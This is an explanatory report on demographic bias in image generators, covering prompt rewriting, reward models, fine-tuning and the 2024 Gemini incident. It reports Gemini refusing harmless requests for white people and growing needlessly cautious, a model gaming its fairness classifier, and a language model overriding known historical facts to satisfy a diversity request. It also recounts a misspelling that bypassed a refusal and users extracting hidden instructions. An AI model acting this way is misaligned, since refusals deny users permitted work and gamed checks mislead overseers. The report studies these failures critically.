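| "kurta" (a long shirt) | India | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |
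| "unpaved" | India | SDXL | 6.7% | 0% |

In each model at least 13 words became significantly more common, and no more than two became rarer. Flattening also rose in every context, although some of the picture scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers seem to have added the shares instead of averaging them, so the picture scores are not comparable with the text scores.

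Image generators can stereotype India even when the prompt isn't rewritten. Flux drew bindis, dhotis and curry, and SDXL drew unpaved streets and barefoot people. Rewriting removed some of SDXL's signs of poverty but added marigolds and auto rickshaws, which are also stereotypes.

The experiment shows that rewriting can cause stereotyped pictures, but it doesn't measure how much of the stereotyping in a commercial product comes from rewriting. In the three commercial systems, on average 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also among the most distinctive in the revised prompts. The rest may have come from the image models.

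GPT-5.4 nano was the only rewriter in the experiment, and the prompts for all four countries were in English. Urman and colleagues later added Switzerland to separate the effect of rewriting from that of language. They compared pictures from a translated prompt, the English prompt with "in Switzerland" added, and a rewrite of that English prompt. Translation mostly changed generic details such as billboards and stovetops, while rewriting added fondue and lederhosen. The median distance from the baseline was 0.78 with SDXL for rewriting alone, and 0.85 to 0.89 for rewriting and translation together. This check covers only one country, but it makes it less likely that the main result depends on English prompts.

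### Words for race, gender and age

Few studies have counted race and gender words in revised prompts. The flattening score would miss many of these words, because TF-IDF gives little weight to words that are common everywhere. A rewriter could add "a young woman" to half the prompts for every country without changing the score much.

DALL·E 3's list for China is an exception. Six of its ten most distinctive words name ethnic groups: Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan. The newer systems' lists for China name none. OpenAI had dropped the rule about stating people's descent from ChatGPT's instructions a year before the researchers collected these prompts, but the rewriter behind the API may still have had a similar one.

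Jun's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation* gives the clearest count, made just after DALL·E 3 launched in 2023. Jun asked ChatGPT for images of "a man", "a woman" and "a person" in six languages and read the 360 revised prompts, which ChatGPT used as file names. Ethnicity appeared in 66% of them and age in 58%. When the request was for "a person", ChatGPT specified a woman 40% of the time, a man 35% and neither in the rest. If the instructions that users posted in October 2023 applied to Jun's requests, ChatGPT did not follow the rule about stating descent in about a third of cases.

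The same instructions from OpenAI did not mention age, but the rewriter often added one, and did so unevenly. It described 35% of the women as young, 13% as elderly and 8% as middle-aged, while men's ages varied more. "Young Asian woman" appeared 23 times and "elderly African man" 11 times. The language of the request also affected ethnicity. The revised prompts mentioned an African person more than half the time when the request was in Zulu and about a fifth of the time when it was in English.

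A later study covers more countries but gives no rates for race or gender. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 to show people from 206 countries in five activities, such as cooking and jogging. The rewriter added "diverse" more often than any other word, and "man", "woman", "traditional" and "Asian" were also in the top ten. It changed a request for a Saudi couple cooking at home into one for a Middle Eastern couple in traditional Saudi clothes.

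The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts behind pictures with traditional clothing and 16.6% of the others. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the word put people in such clothes, because the comparison mixes the five activities. Alsudais's percentages imply that about two thirds of the revised prompts with the word were for cooking, where it could describe the dish. Pictures can also show traditional clothing without the word in the prompt. It appeared in only 4.3% of DALL·E 3's revised prompts for football, yet 23.3% of the football pictures from DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro together showed someone in traditional clothing.

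Some open models have no separate rewriter but use a language model to read the prompt, and that model has a system prompt too. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) decoded the internal representation of neutral prompts such as "a botanist" back into text. The text often contained gendered words, though fewer when the researchers removed the system prompt. The demographics in the text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, which is weak evidence of a link. If 80% of the texts described men and 80% of the pictures showed men, they would match on gender 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

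Removing the system prompt hardly changed who appeared. On a scale where 0 is an even split among groups and 1 is the most skewed, the average score across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. On occupation prompts, a fixed instruction to be fair slightly increased the skew in both models. Having the language model write a new instruction for each prompt worked better but still left the pictures far from an even split, lowering the score from 0.859 to 0.804 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.746 for SANA 1.5.

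### When the rewriter leaves people undescribed

A rewriter affects who appears even when it adds no demographic words, because the image model then uses its own default. For *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (2024), Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write 80 short stories about pastors, rappers, judges and poets without stating anyone's demographics. ChatGPT-4o then turned each story into a prompt for DALL·E 3. The main figure was a man in 76 of the 80 pictures and white in 72. Women appeared in the background of 60 pictures, and non-white people in the background of 25.

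Ferreira describes this as treating a dominant group as the unstated norm, so other people appear mainly when something in the scene gives a reason to include them. The only non-white poet was performing at a "cultural festival". The paper prints one revised prompt in which the poet is giving a university lecture and has no stated race or gender, so DALL·E 3 had to supply both.

Ferreira suggests that the long, detailed stories bypassed OpenAI's diversity measures. There may have been little to bypass, since OpenAI had dropped its descent and gender rule months earlier. The study was also small and exploratory, and one person labeled all the pictures.

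In a second test, Ferreira asked ChatGPT-4o for stories about pastors that stated their demographics. Of the 20 pastors in the stories, 15 were non-white and 10 were women, while all 20 in the pictures were white men. The language model could produce a varied group when it had to describe people, but the pictures could not reflect that variety if the revised prompts left it out. Spennemann (2025), in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?*, reached a similar conclusion about the same two models, finding that DALL·E 3 introduced bias in every case where ChatGPT-4o had given it a non-specific prompt.

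## Fine-tuning and preference training

When a revised prompt doesn't specify a person's race, gender or age, the image model's weights determine who appears. A vendor can change those weights through post-training. Users extracted the instructions in ChatGPT's system prompt, but post-training leaves no instructions to extract. It can also affect prompts that the vendor never considered. Some post-training aims at a particular mix of people, while some aims only at better-looking pictures and changes the mix by accident.

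### Training towards a chosen mix

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce a mix that they had set in advance. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model generates a batch of pictures from one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person".
2. A classifier estimates how likely each face is to belong to each group.
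3. The system gives each picture a target group, so that the batch would match the chosen mix with as little change as possible.
4. The system adjusts the weights so that the same starting noise gives a picture closer to its target.

If a batch of ten pictures shows eight men and two women, and the chosen mix is half men and half women, the system in effect tosses ten coins to get a set of target labels. It then gives the "woman" labels to the faces that look most female to the classifier, and averages the result over all possible tosses. The two women keep their label 99% of the time, because that requires only that at least two of the ten labels be "woman". The most female-looking man gets a "woman" label 95% of the time, the next man 83% and the one after that 62%. The system ignores pictures whose target is too uncertain, so with a threshold of 80% it would push the first two men towards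 looking female and leave the third unchanged in that round.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, has three parts:

L = L_align + λ₁ L_img + λ₂ L_face

L_align = −(1/N) Σ log h(target | image)

Here N is the number of pictures, h is the probability that the classifier gives to a picture's target group, and the sum leaves out the uncertain targets. If the target is a woman and the classifier gives that a 10% probability, the picture adds 2.3 to the sum, compared with 0.1 at 90%. L_img penalises pictures that differ from what the original model would have drawn from the same noise, and L_face penalises faces that don't resemble any real face in a reference collection. The λs set the weights of these two penalties.

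This loss is hard to reduce because each of the model's many drawing steps depends on the one before, so the exact calculation of how each weight affected the result becomes huge and erratic. In a trial, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. Shen and colleagues solved this with an approximation that treats the input to each step as fixed and counts every step equally.

The model was trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The bias score is the difference between two groups' shares of the images, averaged over every pair of groups. If every image shows the same gender, the gender score is 1. If every image shows the same race, the race score is only 0.5, because race is divided into four groups rather than two.

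| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender bias (worst = 1) | Racial bias (worst = 0.5) | People aged about 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20.2% |
| Trained on gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 14.7% |
| Trained on gender, race and age | 0.15 | 0.09 | 24.8% |

A gender score of 0.67 means a split of about 84 to 16 in a typical occupation, and 0.16 means about 58 to 42. With 60 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance, so little of the skew was left. The racial result is less impressive than it looks because one of the four groups combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, whom the classifiers could not reliably tell apart. A model could therefore reach the target without drawing anyone Latino.

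The age column shows that training on gender and race made older people rarer, until Shen and colleagues added a 25% target for them. Training on race alone also worsened the gender score, from 0.67 to 0.74. A vendor that leaves an attribute out of its targets can therefore worsen bias on that attribute. The 25% target shows that the method doesn't require an even split, so a vendor could use it to aim for population shares or the make-up of a profession.

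Most of these results come from training the text encoder, the part of the model that turns the prompt into numbers. This reduced gender bias to 0.23. Training only five artificial "words" placed in front of each prompt reduced it to 0.24. Training the part that draws the picture reduced it to 0.22 but sometimes spoiled the skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier labeled as one gender but people would see as the other. The model had partly learned to exploit the classifier's errors, which is a risk whenever a classifier is used to define the training goal.

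Later researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust the numerical form of the prompt while the image is being generated. They report fairer results on Stable Diffusion than other training-free methods, with competitive image quality. DiffLens, a 2025 method, changes the model's internal activity during generation.

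### Prompts that bring the skew back

Shen and colleagues trained on prompts with one sentence pattern, and the effect was weaker on prompts that didn't follow it. On 40 more natural prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the racial bias score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, went looking for prompts on which such models fail. In their search, a language model writes a prompt word by word, with instructions not to mention gender or race. At each word, the system scores the possible continuations on two things, how natural the text is and how strongly it pushes the image model towards, say, men:

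score(prompt) = log P(prompt) + λ log P(man | prompt)

The language model supplies the first probability. The second comes from small classifiers that read the image model's internal activity, averaged over several starting noises. A larger λ puts more weight on finding skew.

The researchers collected 100 prompts with each method, removed any that revealed the gender, and generated ten pictures from each of the rest. The table shows the share of men for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions.

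| Prompts | Original | Shen and colleagues' version | DiffLens version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard occupation prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written freely by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Written by a language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Found by the search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The debiased models still showed skew, and sometimes it could be found without a sophisticated search. In Shen and colleagues' version, asking a language model for subtly male prompts worked about as well as the search, since the gap between 73% and 76% is within the margin of error. On race, the search did worse than the language model alone. White people made up 28% of that version's pictures from standard prompts, 48% from prompts the language model wrote freely, and 40% from the search for white people.

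The search also failed to find prompts that favour women in Shen and colleagues' version, where only 42% of the pictures showed women, fewer than with standard prompts. The same search reached 66% in the original model. The training therefore seems to have stopped some prompts from producing mostly women, while several prompts still produce mostly men.

The wording of the prompts hints at the cause. The original model depicted 58% of artists as men. Adding "focusing intently" to the prompt raised that to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" made 84% of the artists women. Shen and colleagues' version depicted scientists as women when the prompt put them in a "futuristic lab" with goggles, and as men when it described them as "bespectacled" and surrounded by beakers.

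A search for the worst cases doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. The freely written prompts are a better guide, and they produced a moderate skew. But the finding matters more for commercial products than for Stable Diffusion, because their prompt rewriters routinely add expressions, clothes and equipment to short requests. A vendor that trained its image model only on prompts like "a photo of a doctor" would be correcting the model's output for prompts it seldom receives.

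### How preference training moves a default

In preference training, researchers use people's choices between pictures to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a picture. They then train the generator to produce pictures with higher predicted ratings. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most open-weight models on LMArena's text-to-image leaderboard, which ranks generators by users' votes, have had some training of this kind.

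In its standard form, the training looks for a new distribution p that earns a high average reward r without moving too far from the old one:

maximise Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p_old(x)]

Each x is a possible picture. The second sum measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one picture to another gains nothing, which requires r(x) − β log [p(x) / p_old(x)] to be the same for every picture. Rearranging gives:

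p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Each picture's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and the resulting values are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of a model's doctors are women, and pictures of women score higher than pictures of men by exactly β. The odds of a woman start at 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. Training multiplies them by e, about 2.72, which gives 1.17, or a share of 54%. Larger advantages push the share much further:

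| Score advantage for women | Share of women | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.88 |
| β | 54% | 1.00 |
| 2β | 76% | 0.80 |
| 3β | 90% | 0.48 |
| 4β | 96% | 0.25 |

This result can arise even if raters were only picking the nicer picture and the engineers never looked at gender. A vendor can also move down the table while raters' preferences stay the same, because halving β has the same effect as doubling the advantage. A little preference training may therefore make a male-dominated default more even, while more of the same training may make it female-dominated.

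Reward advantages for different attributes add up. If young faces and female faces each earn β more reward, pictures of young women earn 2β more than pictures of older men. As β shrinks towards zero, the model puts nearly all its probability on the few pictures with the highest reward, so variety of every kind disappears. Real training only approximates the formula, because developers usually stop before the model reaches the maximum and some methods have no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

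### What raters and reward models favour

Three widely used reward models were trained on preferences collected in different ways. PickScore's data came from a website that told users to click the image they "personally prefer". According to *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025), HPSv2 was trained on 798,000 choices covering 433,760 pairs of images, and ImageReward on 137,000 comparisons by experts, who considered fidelity, harmlessness and how well each image matched its text.

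Mannering and colleagues tested whether people favor attractive faces in such comparisons. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only those two removes most differences in image quality. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality". The effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just ranked it highly.

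Reward models also tend to give more attractive faces higher scores. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, then checked which edits raised the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five preference models they tested, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68). Youth came second for PickScore, at 0.56. ImageReward was less affected (0.30), possibly because its raters had stricter instructions. An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its age or gender, so the test does not isolate attractiveness. On real, unedited photographs, the correlation for a newer model, HPSv3, was weaker, at 0.35.

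Race and gender also affect the scores. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave white people the highest scores and Asian people the lowest, even when the accompanying text was negative, such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scores followed US labour statistics, with men scoring higher in male-dominated jobs and women in female-dominated ones. But men still scored higher in many female-dominated jobs, and women did not score higher in male-dominated ones.

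These biases are easy to miss because researchers often use the same reward models to judge whether training has worked. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, evaluates its training method with PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward. If a generator's faces become younger and its score rises, the change looks like an improvement in quality to anyone who checks only the score.

### What happens to the pictures

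*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias from raters' choices to the trained generator. The generator makes videos, but its training used reward models built for still images.

The analysis began with pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. Raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in the public data behind HPSv2.0, and women for 11 of 18 in PickScore's data. The PickScore result is weak evidence of a preference for women, since tossing a coin for each activity would favour women in at least 11 of the 18 about one time in four.

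Cai and colleagues then measured how the reward models scored pictures of men and women doing the same things, and trained the video generator separately with each reward model. The prompts named an activity and an ethnicity but no gender.

| Reward model used in training | Its average score advantage for men (standard deviations) | Men in the videos afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
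| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Each reward model shifted the videos toward its own preference. The generator was the same each time, which is good evidence that the reward model caused the change. HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 are successive versions of one model, yet they shifted the mix of people shown in opposite directions, so a vendor could reverse its default just by updating its reward model. The reversal is hard to explain because the developers of HPSv2.1 have not released its training data.

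An existing video model, T2V-Turbo, complicates the result. Its developers trained it with HPSv2.1 and two other models, and it depicted slightly more men than the model it was based on (92%, up from 88%). A reward model's effect can therefore depend on the rest of the training.

Training hardly changed the white majority, although Cai and colleagues say that HPSv2.1 improved the balance. Their score compares each group's share with an even split, but the numbers in their table add up only if that split leaves out groups that never appeared. A generator that stops depicting a group can therefore get a better score. Converted back to shares, the scores show that white people made up 89% of the people depicted before training, compared with 93% after training with HPSv2.1, 87% with HPSv2.0 and 88% with PickScore. With both versions of HPS, Black and East Asian people disappeared from the videos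 when the prompt named no ethnicity.

Mannering and colleagues found the same gender shift in still images. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore, the faces became younger and more female. In the face generator, non-white faces also often became white. Alvero and colleagues could not tell why generated faces are more attractive than real ones, and these experiments make preference training a plausible partial explanation.

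Other tests adjust the starting noise of a single picture until its score rises, without changing the generator's weights. This doesn't reproduce training, but it shows which changes raise a reward model's score. Abdel Magid and colleagues started from noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted it to raise the score. Raising the HPS score turned 89.2% of the non-white figures white, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for the text-matching model CLIP. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

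Part of this change may come from the generator returning to its default. The researchers had to search for the starting noise because these generators rarely draw such people unprompted, so almost any disturbance might bring back a white man. However, when they lowered the score instead of raising it, non-white figures mostly kept their race, which suggests that the reward models caused much of the change.

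The same study found that raising the PickScore sexualised women. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, even though the prompts were as ordinary as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". A product with an output filter would then block pictures of women more often.

Optimizing an image for a reward model's score can even work against the user's prompt. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. The predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 should in principle reward a picture for matching its prompt, but here its bias toward attractive faces had a stronger effect on the score.

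### Using preferences to steer

A vendor could also use preference training to change the mix of people deliberately. Cai and colleagues built 2.94 million pairs of pictures that matched in activity and ethnicity but differed in gender. They labeled the picture of the woman as better in every pair, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a video generator. The share of men in the generated videos fell from 90% to 65%. When they reversed the labels, it rose to 98%.

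They did not try a neutral reward model because they expected it to leave the male majority in place. The formula supports this, because if images of men and women score the same, training multiplies both shares by the same factor and their ratio does not change. To reduce the share of men from 90% to half, images of women would need to score about 2.2β higher than images of men.

A weakness of this approach is that a fixed preference for women keeps shifting the mix even when it is already balanced. By the same formula, an advantage of 2.2β for women would balance a prompt that started at 90% men, but it would turn an even split into 90% women. Shen and colleagues' method avoids this because it sets its targets from the current batch and stops adjusting the model once the mix is right.

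The size of the effect is also hard to predict from a reward model's scores alone. The reward model that Cai and colleagues built to favour women gave them an average advantage of 0.74 standard deviations, compared with only 0.10 for HPSv2.1, yet HPSv2.1 shifted the videos slightly further. A vendor would therefore have to measure the mix of people the generator produces after training.

Removing an unwanted preference from the scores may be easier. Mannering and colleagues subtracted the part of each score that attractiveness predicted. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not test a generator trained on the corrected scores.

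### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o

Vendors say much less about their own post-training. OpenAI's March 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generation compares the people in GPT-4o's images with those in DALL·E 3's. The test used prompts for individuals and for groups, such as "three construction workers", with 20 attempts at each prompt. OpenAI measured variety as entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even spread.

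| Measure | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
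| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

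OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o is less biased on all of its metrics. That is true of the entropy scores and the share of prompts with mixed results, which OpenAI considers the most useful measures, but the gains were uneven. In pictures of individuals, the white share fell by 23 percentage points and the Black share rose by 19, while East Asian people became rarer. Neither model drew a measurable share of Southeast Asian people or of people with very dark skin. Gender improved least, and more than half of the prompts for individuals still produced 20 pictures of the same gender. The card has no results for age.

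OpenAI writes that its data "doesn't suggest there's a single 'correct' or ideal balance". It wants the model to fill in missing details with a relevant range of possibilities instead of always choosing the most common group. Eventually, it aims for a default that suits each user's location. Such a default would be closer to Adobe's approach than to the worldwide mix OpenAI had announced for DALL·E 2.

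The card also states that users can change the default through personalisation settings or by naming attributes in the prompt. If a user names attributes, OpenAI expects the model to comply "even if that means being historically inaccurate". OpenAI says it aims to check in its tests that the model respects such preferences, but the card gives no results. The card does report a test of prompts that named subjects with a known appearance, such as "the founding fathers", but specified no attributes. GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected attributes 97% of the time and DALL·E 3's 92%.

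How OpenAI achieved the improvement is unclear. The card says the company will develop "more effective post-training mitigations", including more diverse examples in the post-training data. This implies that some mitigations already existed, but the card doesn't describe them. It doesn't say whether OpenAI used a reward model for the pictures, what its raters saw or whether it trained towards a target mix. (Google's word for its steering of Gemini, "tuning", is just as vague.)

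The comparison with DALL·E 3 can't answer these questions either, because the architecture and training changed together, and perhaps the revised prompts did too. OpenAI also doesn't report how many prompts it used or how it labeled race, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test exactly even with full access to both products.

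## When steering contradicts history or context

A prompt can strongly imply a person's race and gender without stating them. Every pope on the Catholic Church's official list has been a man, and the Founding Fathers of the United States were white men. Over-correction is steering that adds diversity where the prompt or the historical facts exclude it. In February 2024, it led Google to stop its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, and even paying users waited six months for the feature to return.

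### Three weeks of Gemini images

Google added image generation to Gemini, previously called Bard, at the start of that month, using a separate model called Imagen 2. About a week later, according to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, a user named Peter Gostev published a way to make Gemini reveal its hidden instructions for images. He observed that Gemini's rewritten prompts explicitly mentioned different ethnicities.

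The wider outcry began around 20 February, when users posted Gemini's results for historical requests. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* describes images of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Asking for accuracy didn't reliably help. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows kings with unlikely origins that Gemini drew for "a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king". Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, quotes a user who said such a request made the Founding Fathers even less accurate. One possible reason is that "historically accurate" doesn't specify a race, so a system that checked only whether the user had stated one would still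 treat the prompt as underspecified.

Gemini also refused many requests for white people. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a user who asked for a white family. Gemini replied that it was "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race", then drew a Black family. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that requests for a glamour shot of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple worked, while requests for a white couple did not, so Gemini was not following the rule it gave in its reply.

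Bangkok Post's *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies* reports that Gemini at first refused one user's request to draw a German soldier in 1943. When the user tried again and misspelled "soldier", Gemini drew several people of colour in German uniforms. The misspelling may have got the request past a keyword filter, but a chat model can also refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

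All of these cases come from pictures and replies that users chose to post, so they show that Gemini made such mistakes but not how often.

### What Google explained and what it left out

On Wednesday 21 February, Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, acknowledged the historical errors. He wrote that Google would keep reflecting its global user base in open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical contexts had "more nuance to them". Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people the next morning.

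On Friday, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave a fuller account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

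AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* fairly calls this a "partial explanation". "Tuned" could refer to instructions for the chat model, further training of Imagen 2, or both, and news reports interpreted it differently. Michigan Public, which carried a report by the US broadcaster NPR, wrote that Google had "fine-tuned" the image generator. Ars Technica thought Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary" into the prompt, much as OpenAI's DALL·E systems had added words for race and gender.

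Prompt rewriting is the more likely explanation. It fits Gostev's observation and a description of the system that another user claimed to have obtained from Gemini. But a chat model can generate a false account of how it works, so this evidence is weaker than the words that DALL·E 2 accidentally drew on signs. Google published neither the instructions nor any rewritten prompts. It also did not say what mix of people it was aiming for, how it had tested the feature, or why the product had become more cautious "over time" in the three weeks since its launch.

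Google also did not explain why Gemini refused requests for white people so much more often. In *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Platformer attributes the refusals to prompt rewriting and suspects a bug rather than a policy. The chat model may have had instructions to vary ethnicity and refused requests for only white people because they conflicted with those instructions, while a request for a Black family seemed to serve the same aim. This is a guess, but it would connect the two faults Raghavan described.

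Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a simpler reason, saying the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*). This is plausible, since a short list of historical prompts would probably have exposed the problem before launch. But poor testing does not explain how the system produced the errors.

### The return of people

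Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to have the feature back within weeks, according to PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. In early March, Brin said Gemini should already be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. But Google did not restore pictures of people until late August, when TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024) reported the relaunch with a new model, Imagen 3.

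Paying subscribers got an early version first, starting in English. Google's announcement, *New in Gemini*, mentioned technical improvements, better test sets, "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and clear product principles, but again left out how Gemini decided whom to depict. The new version did not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children.

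Free users got Imagen 3 in October but still could not generate people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that some free accounts began to get this ability in about February 2025. The pause therefore lasted six months for some users and about a year for others.

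### What diversity instructions did to accuracy

The Gemini pictures prompted researchers to measure how much historical accuracy suffers when someone asks for diversity. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They could not include Gemini because Google had turned off the feature that produced those pictures. Both tested models have long since been superseded, so the results are now historical.

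The DoFaiR benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry lists a historical event, a group of participants, which races or genders took part, and which were in the majority. GPT-4o generated the events and groups, then filled in the demographic facts using passages the researchers retrieved from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

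For each entry, the researchers asked for a picture showing the faces of representative members of the group. They then repeated the request with one of two additions. One asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", and the other stated that anyone could belong to the group regardless of gender, skin color or race. A program called FairFace labeled each face it found with one of seven races and one of two genders.

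The main score counts how many of these categories the picture gets right, whether by including or leaving them out:

Accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly absent) / all groups

Say everyone at an event was white, but the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture is right about whether five of the seven races were present, so it scores 71%.

Averaged over the two additions, diversity rose in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, so both happened in about 35% of all race cases. For gender, diversity rose in 38.6% of cases and accuracy fell in 68.1% of those, or about 26% of all gender cases. Adding a group to a picture does not always make it less accurate, because some of the original pictures were missing people who were really there.

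The pictures were also far from accurate before anyone asked for diversity. DALL·E 3 scored 64.9% on race, which means it got about 2.5 of the seven groups wrong. Asking for diversity raised that to about 3.0. Some of the initial errors may come from DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting, which OpenAI applied by default, but Stable Diffusion has no rewriter and scored about the same (63.7%). FairFace may have caused others, since mislabeling one face is enough to count a race that nobody would see in the picture.

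### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by giving DALL·E 3 more information. In one version, a language model described the participants' race or gender from its training alone before the request went to the image model. In the other, it summarised relevant passages from Wikipedia. For comparison, they told a language model only to "think step by step". The table gives DALL·E 3's accuracy with each of the two diversity phrases, with the figure for "from diverse groups" first.

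| Request to DALL·E 3 | Accuracy on race | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Diversity phrase | 56.6%, 56.4% | 71.7%, 69.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8%, 62.9% | 70.0%, 71.8% |
| With facts from the model's memory | 66.1%, 60.9% | 80.2%, 78.1% |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 68.6%, 69.5% | 77.5%, 79.3% |

Adding facts from Wikipedia raised accuracy on race by 12 to 13 percentage points, a relative gain that the paper reports as "over 22%". With these facts added, DALL·E 3 got about 2.2 of the seven races wrong, slightly fewer than with no diversity phrase. On gender, the facts roughly cancelled the effect of the phrase. One of the gender results is doubtful, because the paper gives identical scores for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion with the first phrase.

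Reasoning alone nearly restored accuracy on race but barely improved it on gender. In some cases, the language model correctly identified that only men had taken part, then planned how to include women anyway because the prompt included a request for diversity and did not give priority to historical accuracy.

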